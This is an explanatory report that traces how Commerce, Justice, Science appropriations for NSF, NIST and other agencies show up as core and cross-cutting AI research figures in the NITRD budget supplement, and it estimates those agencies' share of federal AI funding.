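# How Senate CJS appropriations feed the federal AI research totals in NITRD budget supplements

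## The CJS spending bill and the federal report on AI research

About twenty U.S. government departments and agencies fund artificial intelligence research from their own budgets, so there is no single federal budget for it. Congress sets those agency budgets in twelve separate spending bills each year. The closest figure to a national total comes from a supplement to the President's budget that the White House sends to Congress. Agencies report their spending on computing research, including AI, for the supplement, and officials add up the amounts.

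One of the twelve bills, the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS) appropriations bill, funds the Departments of Commerce and Justice and several science agencies. Two of the agencies it funds are important for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a primary source of federal money for university research outside medicine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI systems. Money is hard to trace from the CJS bill to the supplement mainly because Congress divides it by account in the bill, while the White House divides it by subject in the supplement.

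### How the CJS bill becomes law

AI research is a small item in a large bill. For fiscal year (FY) 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, Congress provided $82.6 billion in the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The Justice Department received $37.1 billion of this, the science agencies $33.2 billion and the Commerce Department $11.1 billion. The FBI and the federal prisons together received about $19 billion, more than twice NSF's entire budget.

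Each year's bill begins with budget requests from the agencies. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the process for NIST. The institute sends its request to the Commerce Department, Commerce sends one to the Office of Management and Budget (the White House budget office), and the President then sends Congress a budget for the whole government. The cycles overlap, so during FY2026 NIST had a spending plan for the current year under review, a request for FY2027 before Congress and another for FY2028 in preparation.

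Congress does not have to follow the President's request. In the Senate, the CJS subcommittee of the Appropriations Committee drafts a bill, and the full committee then holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the draft and vote on it. The House Appropriations Committee writes its own version. Negotiators reconcile the two, both chambers vote on the result, and the President signs it. If the new fiscal year starts before the bill becomes law, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually near the previous year's level.

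The Senate committee approved its version of the FY2026 bill by 19 votes to 10 in July 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The House took up the reconciled text, packaged with two other spending bills, on 8 January 2026, and President Trump signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year. Figures from a Senate draft can remain in the final law. In its summary of the reconciled bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee noted that negotiators had kept the Senate's $128 million for the upkeep of NIST's buildings.

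Congress has not yet finished the FY2027 bill. The House committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to the American Educational Research Association (AERA)'s *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee did not release a text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), until 12 November. It carries Senator Jerry Moran's name, is marked as a draft for markup, and has zeros in place of a bill number. When the text came out, the full committee had not announced a meeting to consider it, according to Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. By early December, Congress was negotiating another stopgap because existing funding would run out on 11 December, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026),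 in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*.

"The Senate figure" for FY2027 therefore means a subcommittee's proposal. The amounts for NSF and NIST differ widely from stage to stage. The Senate draft amounts come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which rounds them.

| Agency (millions of dollars) | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee | FY2027 Senate draft |
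|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 | about 7,000 | about 8,800 |
| NIST | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 | about 1,100 |

Appropriators in both chambers rejected most of the President's proposed cut to NSF. The FY2026 amount in the NIST row includes $663 million for projects that members of Congress chose by name, many of them outside the institute's own work. Without those projects, NIST received $1,183.9 million.

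### Accounts and the explanatory statement

Congress appropriates money to accounts, which can be very broad, and neither NIST nor NSF has an account specifically for AI. The two accounts that matter most for AI research are NIST's Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which received $1,249.2 million in FY2026, and NSF's Research and Related Activities, which received $7,176.5 million, about four-fifths of NSF's funds. NIST also has accounts for industrial technology services and construction, and NSF has others for science education, major research facilities and operating costs.

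The text of the law, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), covers the NIST research account in one paragraph that does not mention AI. Congress appropriates $1,249,239,000 and reserves $405,331,366 of it for named projects. That leaves $843.9 million for the institute's laboratories, slightly less than the $857.2 million they had in FY2025. The account as a whole grew by almost half, so an analyst who used its total to measure NIST's research would wrongly conclude that research funding rose.

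The explanatory statement that accompanies the bill specifies in more detail how agencies should split the money among programs. Section 4 of the FY2026 act gives this statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a conference committee, the joint House and Senate panel that traditionally reconciles two versions of a bill. For the named projects, Congress also incorporated the statement's project table into the law by reference and barred NIST from moving the money to any other purpose.

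Amounts for AI appear at this lower level. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House put FY2026 funding for NIST's AI work at $55 million, including $10 million for CAISI. Appropriators sometimes name AI without giving an amount. The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI, quantum information science and weather research among the fields that the committee wants NSF, NIST and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to pursue.

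### The supplement to the President's budget

The second document comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 created the program under an earlier name and required an annual report to Congress. Congress has since reauthorized the program three times, most recently in 2017.

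A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council prepares the report. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) manages the council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. OSTP's $8 million budget comes from the CJS bill.

The newest edition is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May 2026. Its three columns show actual funding for FY2024, estimates for FY2025 based on what Congress enacted, and the President's request for FY2026. By the time it appeared, the request was a year old and Congress had enacted the FY2026 funds.

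AI had no category of its own in these reports until 2019. In February of that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," which called for a standard way of counting AI research money across the government. NITRD then worked with the agencies to create an AI category and to track AI work reported under other headings. The first consolidated figures, for nondefense research, came with the FY2020 budget request.

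The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 made this practice a legal requirement. It also extended the reporting to the National AI Research Institutes, a group of research centers led by NSF, whose funding first appeared in the FY2022 report. The act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger defense act, and the council's latest supplement gives its year as 2021 rather than 2020.

### The twelve categories and the two kinds of AI money

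Agencies sort all their NITRD funding into twelve subject categories called Program Component Areas (PCAs). The council periodically reviews the list and can change it. The table shows the FY2026 request for each category and the part that agencies count as AI research, both in millions of dollars.

| Category | Subject | FY2026 request | Counted as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Communication Networks and Systems | Wireless, optical and quantum networks | 572.2 | 41.0 |
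| Artificial Intelligence | Research whose main purpose is AI | 1,834.0 | 1,834.0 |
| Computing-Enabled Human Interaction, Communication, and Augmentation | How people work with and through computers | 367.0 | 97.1 |
| Computing-Enabled Networked Physical Systems | Computers that sense and control physical equipment | 91.5 | 13.1 |
| Cyber Security and Privacy | Protection of systems and data | 502.9 | 65.6 |
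| Education and Workforce | Computing in teaching and training | 151.0 | 42.6 |
| Electronics for Networking and Information Technology | Chip design and testing | 1,071.3 | 2.3 |
| Enabling R&D for High-Capability Computing Systems | New kinds of powerful computer | 282.0 | 77.3 |
| High-Capability Computing Infrastructure and Applications | Running and using powerful computers | 1,429.8 | 153.1 |
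| Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Systems | Robots | 278.7 | 26.3 |
| Large-Scale Data Management and Analysis | Handling and analyzing large data sets | 1,073.4 | 416.7 |
| Software Productivity, Sustainability, and Quality | Better and safer software | 178.3 | 53.6 |

Core AI is funding primarily for AI research, which agencies report in the AI category. Cross-cutting AI is the AI-related part of funding reported in the other eleven categories. Core AI includes research on machine learning, general methods for machine vision, and algorithms for processing human language. Agencies report work on robots under robotics and work on general data management under the data category, even when it involves AI.

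NITRD draws some fine distinctions between AI and other research categories. It places research on security problems unique to AI in the AI category and other cybersecurity research under cybersecurity. It counts a neuromorphic chip, whose design imitates the brain, as core AI if its designers optimized it for neural networks, but it places general research on neuromorphic computing under high-capability computing systems.

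The robotics figures for NIST illustrate the bookkeeping. The institute reported $9.1 million under robotics in the FY2026 request and identified $2.9 million of this as AI research. The whole $9.1 million stays in the robotics category. The $2.9 million appears a second time, in a separate table of cross-cutting AI, so that readers can add it to the core figure. For the government as a whole, in millions of dollars:

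1,834.0 (core AI) + 988.8 (cross-cutting AI) = 2,822.8 (AI total)

This is the "just over $2.8 billion" that the council gives as the AI request for FY2026. It makes up about 36 percent of the NITRD total of $7,832.1 million, so adding the two would count the AI money twice. The core figure leaves out about a third of the AI total, and more than two-fifths of the omitted money is for data management and analysis.

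The council does not divide the AI category any further. Its description of the category includes work to make AI systems easier to interpret and control, and to build benchmarks and evaluation methods for them. Agencies do not report separate amounts for these subjects, so the supplement gives no federal total for AI safety research.

### CJS agencies in the supplement

Many agencies in the supplement, including the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon, get their money from other appropriations bills. The CJS bill funds six of the agencies with budget lines, and together they account for roughly a fifth of the AI total in the FY2026 request. Five more CJS-funded bodies take part in NITRD but have no budget line.

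| Agency | Part of the CJS bill | FY2026 NITRD request (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Science | 836.4 |
| NIST | Commerce | 201.8 |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Science | 69.8 |
| NOAA | Commerce | 47.6 |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | Commerce | 26.1 |
| National Institute of Justice | Justice | 8.2 |
| Census Bureau | Commerce | no line |
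| Patent and Trademark Office | Commerce | no line |
| International Trade Administration | Commerce | no line |
| FBI | Justice | no line |
| OSTP | Science | no line |

These amounts cover all computing research, so an agency can have a budget line without any AI funding. NTIA, which advises the President on communications policy, reports its entire amount under communication networks. The council's text lists NTIA among the agencies that report in the AI category, but the tables show no core or cross-cutting AI funding for it in any of the three years.

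A seat on the subcommittee that oversees NITRD also does not determine whether an agency has a budget line. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists the Patent and Trademark Office as a member of that subcommittee and NTIA only as a participating non-member. In the 2026 edition, NTIA has a budget line and the Patent and Trademark Office does not.

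## How NIST and NSF appropriations become AI figures

Congress sets the size of each NIST and NSF account and sometimes a minimum for AI work. Agency officials then decide which programs to fund and how much of that funding to report as AI research in the supplement. Congress does not vote on those reported amounts. The supplement's tables combine amounts based on enacted law with amounts the President only proposed, so an agency's AI figure for a given year can change by more than 40 percent between editions.

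### From account to table

In FY2025, Congress provided $857.2 million for NIST's laboratories. NIST reported $207.2 million in total computing research, including $47.1 million of core AI. It identified another $8.4 million of AI research within the other computing categories. Its AI total was therefore $55.5 million, or about 6.5 percent of the laboratory money. NSF's AI total of $890.1 million was about 10 percent of its appropriation.

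After Congress funds the accounts and issues the explanatory statement, each agency draws up a spending plan that divides the money among its programs. Officials have the most freedom where the statement gives no amount, but they do not always follow explicit limits. According to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, Senate appropriators complain in their FY2027 report language that the administration broke earlier limits on cuts to NSF's directorates, the agency's main research divisions. The foundation also says the Senate drafts contain new or stronger reporting rules, some of which cover spending plans.

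The agencies next sort their programs into the twelve NITRD categories. NSF's figures draw on both its research and education accounts. For programs outside the AI category, the agency also estimates how much of the work counts as AI. The National Science and Technology Council defines that portion as work that "directly supports or advances AI capabilities," but its 2026 supplement contains no formula for measuring it.

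NSF appears to calculate its cross-cutting AI funding by applying round percentages to whole categories instead of adding up individual grants. In its FY2026 request, the AI portion is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent, within rounding, in ten of the eleven categories outside AI, and zero in the eleventh, chip design. The percentages in the table below are NSF's cross-cutting AI funding divided by its total funding in each category.

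| NSF category | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management and analysis | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Robotics | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 29% | 40% | 30% |
| Education and workforce | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| Running and using powerful computers | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| New kinds of powerful computer | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Software quality | 10% | 20% | 20% |

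A change in these percentages changes the AI total even if NSF funds the same research. Between FY2024 and FY2025, NSF's funding in the eleven categories fell from $1,464.7 million to $1,412.5 million, but the portion it counted as AI rose from $274.9 million to $340.7 million. AI may actually have become a larger part of the research in these fields during the year, but round percentages for whole categories are too coarse to confirm it.

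Agencies report the results to the NITRD subcommittee, which includes representatives of the White House budget office and has staff support from the program's National Coordination Office. The published guidance consists mostly of category descriptions, column definitions and a few examples of what counts as core or cross-cutting AI. Spending that agencies leave out of their reports is also missing from the tables. For example, the National Science and Technology Council's FY2025 supplement attributed part of a $37.8 million increase in the Pentagon's communications research to a reporting oversight in the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

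### What the three columns contain

The supplement has columns for actual, estimated and requested funding, but none for House or Senate bills. The "actual" figures are final budget authority, the amount the law allowed agencies to commit. A Senate amount can therefore affect the tables only if negotiators keep it in the final law.

Enacted appropriations often differ from the amounts in the Senate bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Senate Bill Summary* lists $1.605 billion for NIST, including $1 billion for research. The committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* gives the enacted amounts as $1.847 billion and $1.25 billion. NSF's funding fell from $9 billion in the Senate bill to $8.75 billion in the law. An estimate of AI funding based on either agency's Senate figure would have started from the wrong amount.

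Budget authority also differs from spending. If an agency holds back money that Congress has provided, the full amount can still appear in the "actual" column unless Congress cancels it. This matters more now that, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, concern is growing in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect, or fail to spend funds.

The largest differences come from treating a request as a budget. The table compares NIST's and NSF's FY2025 requests, published in November 2024, with their FY2025 estimates in the May 2026 edition. The last column gives their FY2026 requests. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

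| | FY2025 request | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST core AI | 84.8 | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| NIST AI total | 94.8 | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| NSF core AI | 493.6 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| NSF AI total | 690.5 | 890.1 | 516.7 |

NIST's AI figure for FY2025 ended up far below its request. NSF's ended up far above, even though its computing research as a whole came in $89 million under the request. Most of NSF's AI gain came from classifying a larger share of its other computing money as AI research. NSF counted about 13 percent of its computing money outside the AI category this way in the request and 24 percent in the later estimate. At the lower percentage, its AI total for FY2025 would have been about $728 million instead of $890.1 million.

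### NIST's FY2025 request

NIST's FY2025 request would have doubled its funding for core AI research, from $41.3 million to $84.8 million. The National Science and Technology Council attributed the $43.5 million increase to an AI initiative in President Biden's budget. NIST's total funding for computing research would have grown by only $34.1 million, because the institute planned small cuts in other categories.

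Congress funded the CJS agencies for FY2025 through a full-year continuing resolution instead of a regular CJS bill. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the resolution reduced some CJS accounts by removing money for local projects that members of Congress had chosen the year before. It also raised funding for two Justice Department accounts.

NIST's core AI research came to $47.1 million, only $5.5 million more than the FY2024 actual figure of $41.6 million. Meanwhile, its total computing budget across the twelve categories fell from $223.9 million to $207.2 million, and its cybersecurity research fell from $92.8 million to $84.0 million. NIST may have moved money from other computing work into AI or reclassified existing projects. The published totals are consistent with both explanations.

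The request appeared in November 2024, after the fiscal year had begun but before Congress had settled its funding. Anyone who cited $84.8 million as NIST's AI budget for FY2025 would have overstated it by 80 percent.

### The FY2026 minimum for NIST's AI work

The FY2026 explanatory statement provides at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and at most $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore follow the statement while giving CAISI less than $10 million.

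The supplement's AI total for NIST in FY2026 is $54.1 million, made up of $47.8 million in core AI and $6.3 million in cross-cutting AI. This total is close to the $55 million minimum, but the two amounts come from different stages of the budget. The $54.1 million is part of the President's request, which would have given NIST's main research account about $757 million. The enacted amount for that account was about $87 million higher, even without the projects that members of Congress chose by name.

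The two amounts may also cover different work. The supplement counts research and development under NITRD's category definitions. The appropriators' minimum covers NIST's AI work in general, which can include guidance for companies or support for technical standards that NIST might not report as research. Congress also did not tie the minimum to NITRD's method of counting, so it is unclear how much of a mixed project, such as one in robotics, NIST would count toward the minimum.

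The $55.5 million that NIST reported for FY2025 is a better comparison. If NIST counts AI work the same way for both purposes, Congress asked it to keep AI funding roughly level in FY2026. The instruction would then have mainly protected AI work from cuts while funding for the laboratories as a whole fell by $13 million.

The supplement has one row for all of NIST, so CAISI's funding will be included in the institute's AI figures and will be hard to identify in any edition. To track it, analysts have to use the explanatory statement and NIST's own budget documents.

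### NSF's FY2026 figures

The supplement's use of the outdated FY2026 request affects NSF's figures most. They assume a budget of about $3.9 billion, although Congress had already provided $8.75 billion. In a footnote, the National Science and Technology Council warns that its FY2026 numbers may not reflect final spending under the full-year appropriations Congress enacted.

The request would have cut NSF's AI total by 42 percent, from an estimated $890.1 million in FY2025 to $516.7 million. Core AI would have fallen by 25 percent, and NSF's computing research in the other eleven categories by 70 percent. Because cross-cutting AI is a percentage of those other categories, it would have fallen by 69 percent, to $104.7 million.

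The council gives two main reasons for the reductions across agencies: actual funding in high-priority areas tends to exceed requests because agencies receive and fund more proposals, and agencies are looking for savings. In giving these reasons, the council does not mention that the President proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half.

A rough calculation gives a sense of how much the tables understate NSF's likely AI funding. It requires NSF's FY2025 appropriation, which Axios' *FBI headquarters dispute holds up the Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025) makes it possible to work out. Senator Chris Van Hollen said that the Senate's FY2026 bill contained $9 billion for NSF, and Senator Jerry Moran described this as a cut of $60 million. The FY2025 amount was therefore about $9,060 million. If NSF devoted the same proportion of its money to AI in FY2026 as in FY2025, the result in millions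 of dollars would be:

890.1 ÷ 9,060 × 8,750 ≈ 860

This figure is illustrative rather than reported, and it is about $343 million higher than the amount in the supplement. Substituting it for NSF's request would raise the federal AI total for FY2026 from $2.8 billion to about $3.2 billion, before any correction for other agencies.

The result depends on the starting figures. Axios also reported the President's proposed cut to NSF as $4.9 billion, or 55.8 percent, which implies an FY2025 budget closer to $8.8 billion. With that base, the calculation gives about $887 million. The assumption about priorities affects the result more. AI made up about 13 percent of the President's smaller request for NSF, compared with about 10 percent of its FY2025 budget. If NSF applied the request's AI share to the money Congress provided, its AI total would be about $1,160 million. NSF could also change the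 percentages it uses for cross-cutting AI, which would change the total.

### The FY2027 bills

The gap between request and appropriation could be just as wide for FY2027, since the House bill and the Senate draft would both give NSF far more than the President requested. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the administration plans to concentrate NSF's money on AI, quantum research and the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative to use AI in science. The administration would also close NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. Under the request, NSF's AI funding could therefore fall by much less than its total budget.

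The Senate draft would keep more of NSF's existing structure. In their report language, Senate appropriators reject the closure of the social science directorate. In their explanatory statement, they also support targeted funding for NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. This matters for the AI figures because the National Science and Technology Council named that directorate as one reason for NSF's larger AI request in FY2025.

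NIST's FY2027 request would cut laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to the agency's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), and add $17.0 million for AI, part of it to expand CAISI. The House committee approved $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the President requested, and added $274.6 million for projects that members chose by name. The budget tracker in AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) excludes such projects from its figures unless otherwise noted, which makes it more useful for following laboratory funding.

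If the council keeps its current columns, the FY2026 and FY2027 amounts will appear in the supplement as follows.

| Amount | Edition and column |
|---|---|
| FY2026 enacted funding, including NIST's AI money | FY2027 edition, estimated; FY2028 edition, actual |
| FY2027 request | FY2027 edition, requested |
| FY2027 House bill | None |
| FY2027 Senate draft | None |
| FY2027 enacted funding | FY2028 edition, estimated; FY2029 edition, actual |

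The continuing resolution expires on 11 December, and another short extension would not give the council a full-year amount to report. If Congress instead extends it for the full year, through September 2027, as it did for FY2025, the FY2027 estimates will come from that law. NIST's additional $17.0 million for AI would then probably depend on whether NIST could take the money from its other work.

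## How much of federal AI research the CJS agencies fund

The agencies in the CJS bill accounted for just under a quarter of the federal AI total in FY2024 and FY2025. The President's FY2026 request, which Congress did not follow, would have reduced their share to about a fifth. NITRD still describes the total as covering only civilian research. If it did, the agencies' FY2025 share would be about 30 percent.

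### The calculation

The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026). In each cell, the first number is core AI and the second is cross-cutting AI.

| | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 550.0 + 274.9 | 549.4 + 340.7 | 412.0 + 104.7 |
| NIST | 41.6 + 10.6 | 47.1 + 8.4 | 47.8 + 6.3 |
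| NASA | 4.0 + 16.7 | 4.0 + 18.0 | 4.0 + 7.6 |
| NOAA | 8.0 + 6.5 | 6.5 + 7.1 | 5.6 + 4.6 |
| National Institute of Justice | 8.2 + 0.7 | 7.6 + 0.6 | 7.6 + 0.6 |
| CJS agencies | 611.8 + 309.4 = 921.2 | 614.6 + 374.8 = 989.4 | 477.0 + 123.8 = 600.8 |
| All agencies | 2,237.0 + 1,674.3 = 3,911.3 | 2,357.4 + 1,833.9 = 4,191.3 | 1,834.0 + 988.8 = 2,822.8 |
| CJS share of AI total | 23.6% | 23.6% | 21.3% |

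NTIA is missing from the table because it reports no AI research. The amounts for individual agencies add up to within $0.2 million of each published federal total, a gap small enough to come from rounding.

The CJS agencies' share of the AI total was the same in FY2024 and FY2025 only because two changes canceled out. Their share of core AI fell from 27.3 to 26.1 percent, while their share of cross-cutting AI rose from 18.5 to 20.4 percent. The rise occurred because NSF counted 24 percent of its other computing research as AI, up from 19 percent in FY2024. If NSF had still counted 19 percent, the CJS share of the AI total would have fallen to 22.2 percent in FY2025.

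In the FY2026 request, the CJS agencies' share of core AI barely changes, at 26.0 percent. Their share of cross-cutting AI drops to 12.5 percent, which accounts for the entire decline in their overall AI share. Because the proposed cuts to NSF spared core AI more than other computing research, the CJS agencies' share would have fallen more in computing research as a whole than in AI. Excluding NTIA, their share of all NITRD funding would have fallen from about 22 percent to 15 percent.

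### NSF's weight in the CJS figure

NSF's $890.1 million made up 90 percent of the CJS agencies' AI funding in FY2025. NIST's $55.5 million was less than 6 percent. NASA reported $22.0 million, NOAA $13.6 million and the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, $8.2 million.

Because of this imbalance, the CJS share is a poor guide to what happens at NIST. If NIST had doubled its AI research in FY2025, the share would have risen by one percentage point, to 24.6 percent. A 10 percent increase at NSF would have raised it to 25.2 percent. Appropriators capped CAISI's FY2026 funding at $10 million, about a quarter of one percent of the FY2025 federal total, so a large change in CAISI's budget would not noticeably change the share.

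The smaller agencies' figures also reflect different ways of counting. NASA reported $4.0 million of core AI in each of the three years. In FY2025, it counted none of its $17.9 million of robotics research as AI, whereas NSF counted 40 percent of its own robotics research. The National Institute of Justice counted all of its computing research as AI that year. These differences have little effect on the CJS share because the amounts are small, but they make it risky to rank the agencies by how much they emphasize AI.

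### Comparison with other agencies

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, report more AI research funding than all the CJS agencies combined. The table shows FY2025 estimates in millions of dollars. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research. The Energy Department includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

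| | Core AI | Cross-cutting AI | AI total | Share of AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 289.2 | 975.7 | 1,264.9 | 30.2% |
| CJS agencies | 614.6 | 374.8 | 989.4 | 23.6% |
| Defense Department | 753.8 | 100.7 | 854.5 | 20.4% |
| Energy Department | 481.0 | 164.7 | 645.7 | 15.4% |
| All others | 218.8 | 218.0 | 436.8 | 10.4% |

NIH leads only when cross-cutting AI funding is included. That funding makes up about 77 percent of NIH's AI total, compared with 38 percent of NSF's. In core AI, NSF's $549.4 million is nearly twice NIH's amount. More than half of NIH's cross-cutting funding is for managing and analyzing large data sets, work in which biomedical researchers often use machine learning without studying AI itself.

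Like NSF, NIH appears to apply fixed percentages to whole categories. In each of the three years, it counted as AI 40.3 percent of its data research, 37.7 percent of its research on human interaction with computers, and 24.3 percent of its spending on running and using powerful computers. The percentages stayed the same even in the FY2026 request, which would have cut NIH's computing research by about 40 percent.

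In FY2025, NIH counted 36 percent of its total computing research outside the AI category as AI. If it had used NSF's 24 percent, its AI total would have been about $936 million and the CJS share 25.6 percent. That change would affect the CJS share about twice as much as doubling NIST's AI research would.

The Energy Department's AI total grew the most between FY2024 and FY2025, from $467.5 million to $645.7 million, which was almost two-thirds of the increase in the federal total. Some of the department's work resembles CAISI's. In the FY2025 request, its nuclear security agency sought $30.0 million more to start building computing infrastructure for testing open-source and commercial AI systems, according to the National Science and Technology Council. The tests would cover safety risks in areas such as critical infrastructure and export control. This money would come from outside the CJS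 bill, so that bill covers only part of the federal work on AI risks.

AI funding is also distributed across agencies very differently from federal research and development funding as a whole. Under the FY2026 request, the Defense Department would have received 62 percent of all research and development funding and NSF 2 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The Defense Department's share of the AI total in the same request is 22.5 percent, and NSF's is 18.3 percent. Part of the gap comes from $37.1 billion that the administration expected the Defense Department to receive through a separate budget law. The gap also exists because the department spends heavily on weapons development and testing, which mostly fall outside NITRD's categories, and because the supplement leaves out some military AI work.

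### Defense research in the total

NITRD's web page describes its AI figures as "nondefense" investments, a description that was accurate at first. NITRD (2019) left the Defense Department and DARPA out of the first AI total, $973.5 million for the FY2020 request, because their AI figures were not public. NITRD (2020) left them out again.

GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* shows that both were in the figures by the FY2023 edition. NITRD did not update the description. The same web page gives an AI request of $3,316.1 million for FY2025, and the National Science and Technology Council's tables for that request show that $676.1 million of it was for DARPA, the military services and other Pentagon organizations.

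Removing the Defense Department's lines raises the CJS share considerably:

| | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department AI, including DARPA | 805.6 | 854.5 | 636.1 |
| AI total without it | 3,105.7 | 3,336.8 | 2,186.7 |
| CJS share | 29.7% | 29.7% | 27.5% |

Much of the nuclear security agency's work is for defense, but NITRD counted its AI research as nondefense in 2020. Removing its $85.5 million as well would raise the FY2025 share to 30.4 percent.

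Even with defense excluded, the CJS agencies' share of federal AI research funding has fallen from 51 percent when the series began to 30 percent. In the 2020 edition, they had $570.4 million of the $1,118.3 million that Congress had provided for nondefense AI research in FY2020. Their funding has grown since then, but NIH's reported AI research grew much faster, from $193.9 million to $1,264.9 million in FY2025. Over the same period, the share of its data research that NIH counted as AI rose from about 7 percent to 40 percent. AI did spread through biomedical research in those years, but an increase this large probably also reflects a broader definition. The CJS agencies' smaller share therefore does not show that Congress moved AI money away from them.

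### Military and intelligence work outside the total

The supplement's figures for the Defense Department cover DARPA, the research organizations of the military services, the Office of the Secretary, and a few smaller bodies such as the Missile Defense Agency. Three organizations with a clear interest in AI take part in NITRD but are not on NITRD's list of those whose funding it counts:

- The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. NITRD noted in 2019 that the agency does not report its funding.
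- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. Some of its research money could be in the figure for the Office of the Secretary, but the tables do not show this.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has no budget line either.

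The supplement also covers only research and development, so it leaves out money that the military spends on buying and operating finished AI systems.

No public figure shows how much AI research these gaps leave out, but older statements give a sense of the scale. In September 2019, Michael Kratsios, then the U.S. chief technology officer, put the Pentagon's AI investments at nearly $1 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). That was about as much as the entire civilian total. His figure included DARPA, which the supplement now counts, as well as the Joint AI Center and Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze drone video. The White House put the center's FY2021 budget at $290 million. The Pentagon later merged the center into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

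If unreported military and intelligence AI research came to $1 billion in FY2025, the CJS share would be 19 percent instead of 23.6 percent. That amount is hypothetical, and the real one could be much larger or smaller. The published figure is best understood as the CJS agencies' share of publicly reported AI research.

### Money from outside the annual CJS bill

The share measures how much AI research the CJS agencies fund, which differs slightly from how much the annual CJS bill pays for because Congress sometimes gives agencies supplemental money on top of their regular appropriations. Earlier editions of the NITRD supplement listed this money on separate lines. In the newest edition, NITRD adds it to the regular amounts and identifies it in notes below the tables.

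Core AI funding for FY2024 includes $30.8 million in supplemental money at NSF and $47.5 million at the Food and Drug Administration. The Food and Drug Administration's supplemental money alone exceeds NIST's core AI funding that year. For FY2025, the notes list $100 million in supplemental money for the Defense Department's AI research and $4.9 million for the Food and Drug Administration's, but none for the CJS agencies.

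With these amounts subtracted, the CJS share rises from 23.2 percent in FY2024 to 24.2 percent in FY2025, while the published figures show no rise. The correction is incomplete because the cross-cutting figures also include supplemental money, and NITRD does not give the amounts. The years are also uncertain, because the November 2024 edition lists both of the Food and Drug Administration's amounts one year earlier.

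NSF also has income that does not depend on annual appropriations. An NSF budget table lists $203.9 million of it for FY2024, about 2 percent of the agency's resources. Most of this came from fees for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, and went to science education. The rest came from donations and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The supplement does not specify whether NSF's AI figures include any of this income. If they include a proportional amount, about $18 million of NSF's FY2024 AI total would have come from these sources, and the annual CJS bill's share would be about half a percentage point lower.

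The Congressional Research Service encountered a similar problem with total federal research and development funding. The administration's estimate for FY2025 was 5 percent below the FY2024 actual amount, even though Congress had kept funding at FY2024 levels. The service listed supplemental money, funds left over from earlier years, cancellations and transfers between accounts as possible causes, but could not determine which explained the difference.

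## Why the figures disagree and how analysts use them

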